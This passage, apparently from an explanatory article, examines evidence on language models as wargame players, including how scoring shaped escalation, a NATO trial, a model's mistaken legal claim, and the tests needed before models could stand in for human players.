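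Some of the caution came from the instructions, which included a penalty for escalation. Across the simulations, models tended to do what the game rewarded.

| Game | What the rules or instructions encouraged | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Out-escalating the opponent | Reached the "tactical use" threshold in 20 of 21 games |
| League and Dawson, first two versions | Players set their own goals | Avoided war |
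| League and Dawson, third version | Red had to settle the dispute on its terms | Used nuclear weapons |
| Wolfe | Limiting escalation | Kept up pressure short of open conflict |

The pattern is only suggestive, because the games used different scenarios and formats, and not all the same models. Still, it is a reason to check how a game was scored before accepting a claim that "AI" is bloodthirsty or cautious.

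The experts' approval is also weaker evidence than a forecast that came true. They knew a model was playing Russia, and they had no human team playing Russia in the same crisis to compare it with. A model can produce moves that look Russian to specialists because it was trained on the same books they have read.

In November 2025, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway tested AI as a player, rules adviser and umpire, in a trial that was mainly about running a game (*From Strategy to Code*, 2025). When AI played the whole game alone, the story was coherent but the AI made critical procedural errors. When it worked with people, it explained the rules well but was poor at applying them accurately until the organisers rewrote them in a more structured format. The centre reported no expert ratings of how realistic the AI's decisions were.

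### What a model player can contribute

Models can already save the people who design and run wargames a lot of work. Panda and Reddie suggest using them to write scenarios, prepare answers to questions players might ask, help people think through an enemy's responses, and search hundreds of pages of notes for patterns. People still make the decisions in such a game, so the results are still evidence about human behaviour.

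A model can also propose moves that the designers had not considered. At Svalbard, ChatGPT declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform and cited an international convention on safety at sea. The Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for such zones. ChatGPT had the law wrong, but a government might well make a false legal claim on purpose, and the attachés had to work out how to answer a plausible one. A strange move is worth adding to a list of possibilities if specialists think a real government could make it, but how often the model makes the move does not show how often a government would.

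In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the London defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay similarly argues for using models to explore how a war might escalate rather than to predict how it will. In his simulations, nuclear weapons tended to appear when a side was about to lose a regional war, well before its survival was at stake. He reports that exercises with people and his own analysis led to the same conclusion. But he had given the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, so the agreement may partly reflect shared sources. The article gives no figures for the simulations or the exercises.

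### Evidence that would justify a proxy

To justify using a model in place of people, researchers would have to show that it predicts what people do in games that cannot have appeared in its training data. Famous crises are a poor test because a model that appears to predict Kennedy's blockade may be repeating the historical record. In League and Dawson's simulations of the Napoleonic Wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

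A fair test would use new games and keep the human results secret until the researchers had fixed the model's version and instructions and recorded its predictions. They would vary conditions such as the deadline, the AI's accuracy or the list of options. If ten of these changes clearly affected people's choices, a model guessing at random would have only about a 1 per cent chance of getting the direction right in at least nine cases. The Stanford game provides just one clear effect to test against.

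The model should also predict better than simpler methods, such as asking a few experts or assuming that people will behave as they did in the last similar game. Its predictions should not depend on how the instructions are worded, but they should differ between a team of pacifists and a team of hawks when real teams differ. One model's success would not show that its successor could pass, so researchers would have to repeat the test after each major update.

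Even a model that passed would only be predicting how people act in a game, and they may act differently in a war. Suppose the model correctly predicts whether a change makes players more or less aggressive in 80 per cent of cases, and real commanders shift in the same direction as the players in 80 per cent. If the two kinds of error are independent, the model is right about the commanders in 68 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. That might be accurate enough for choosing which conditions to test on people next.
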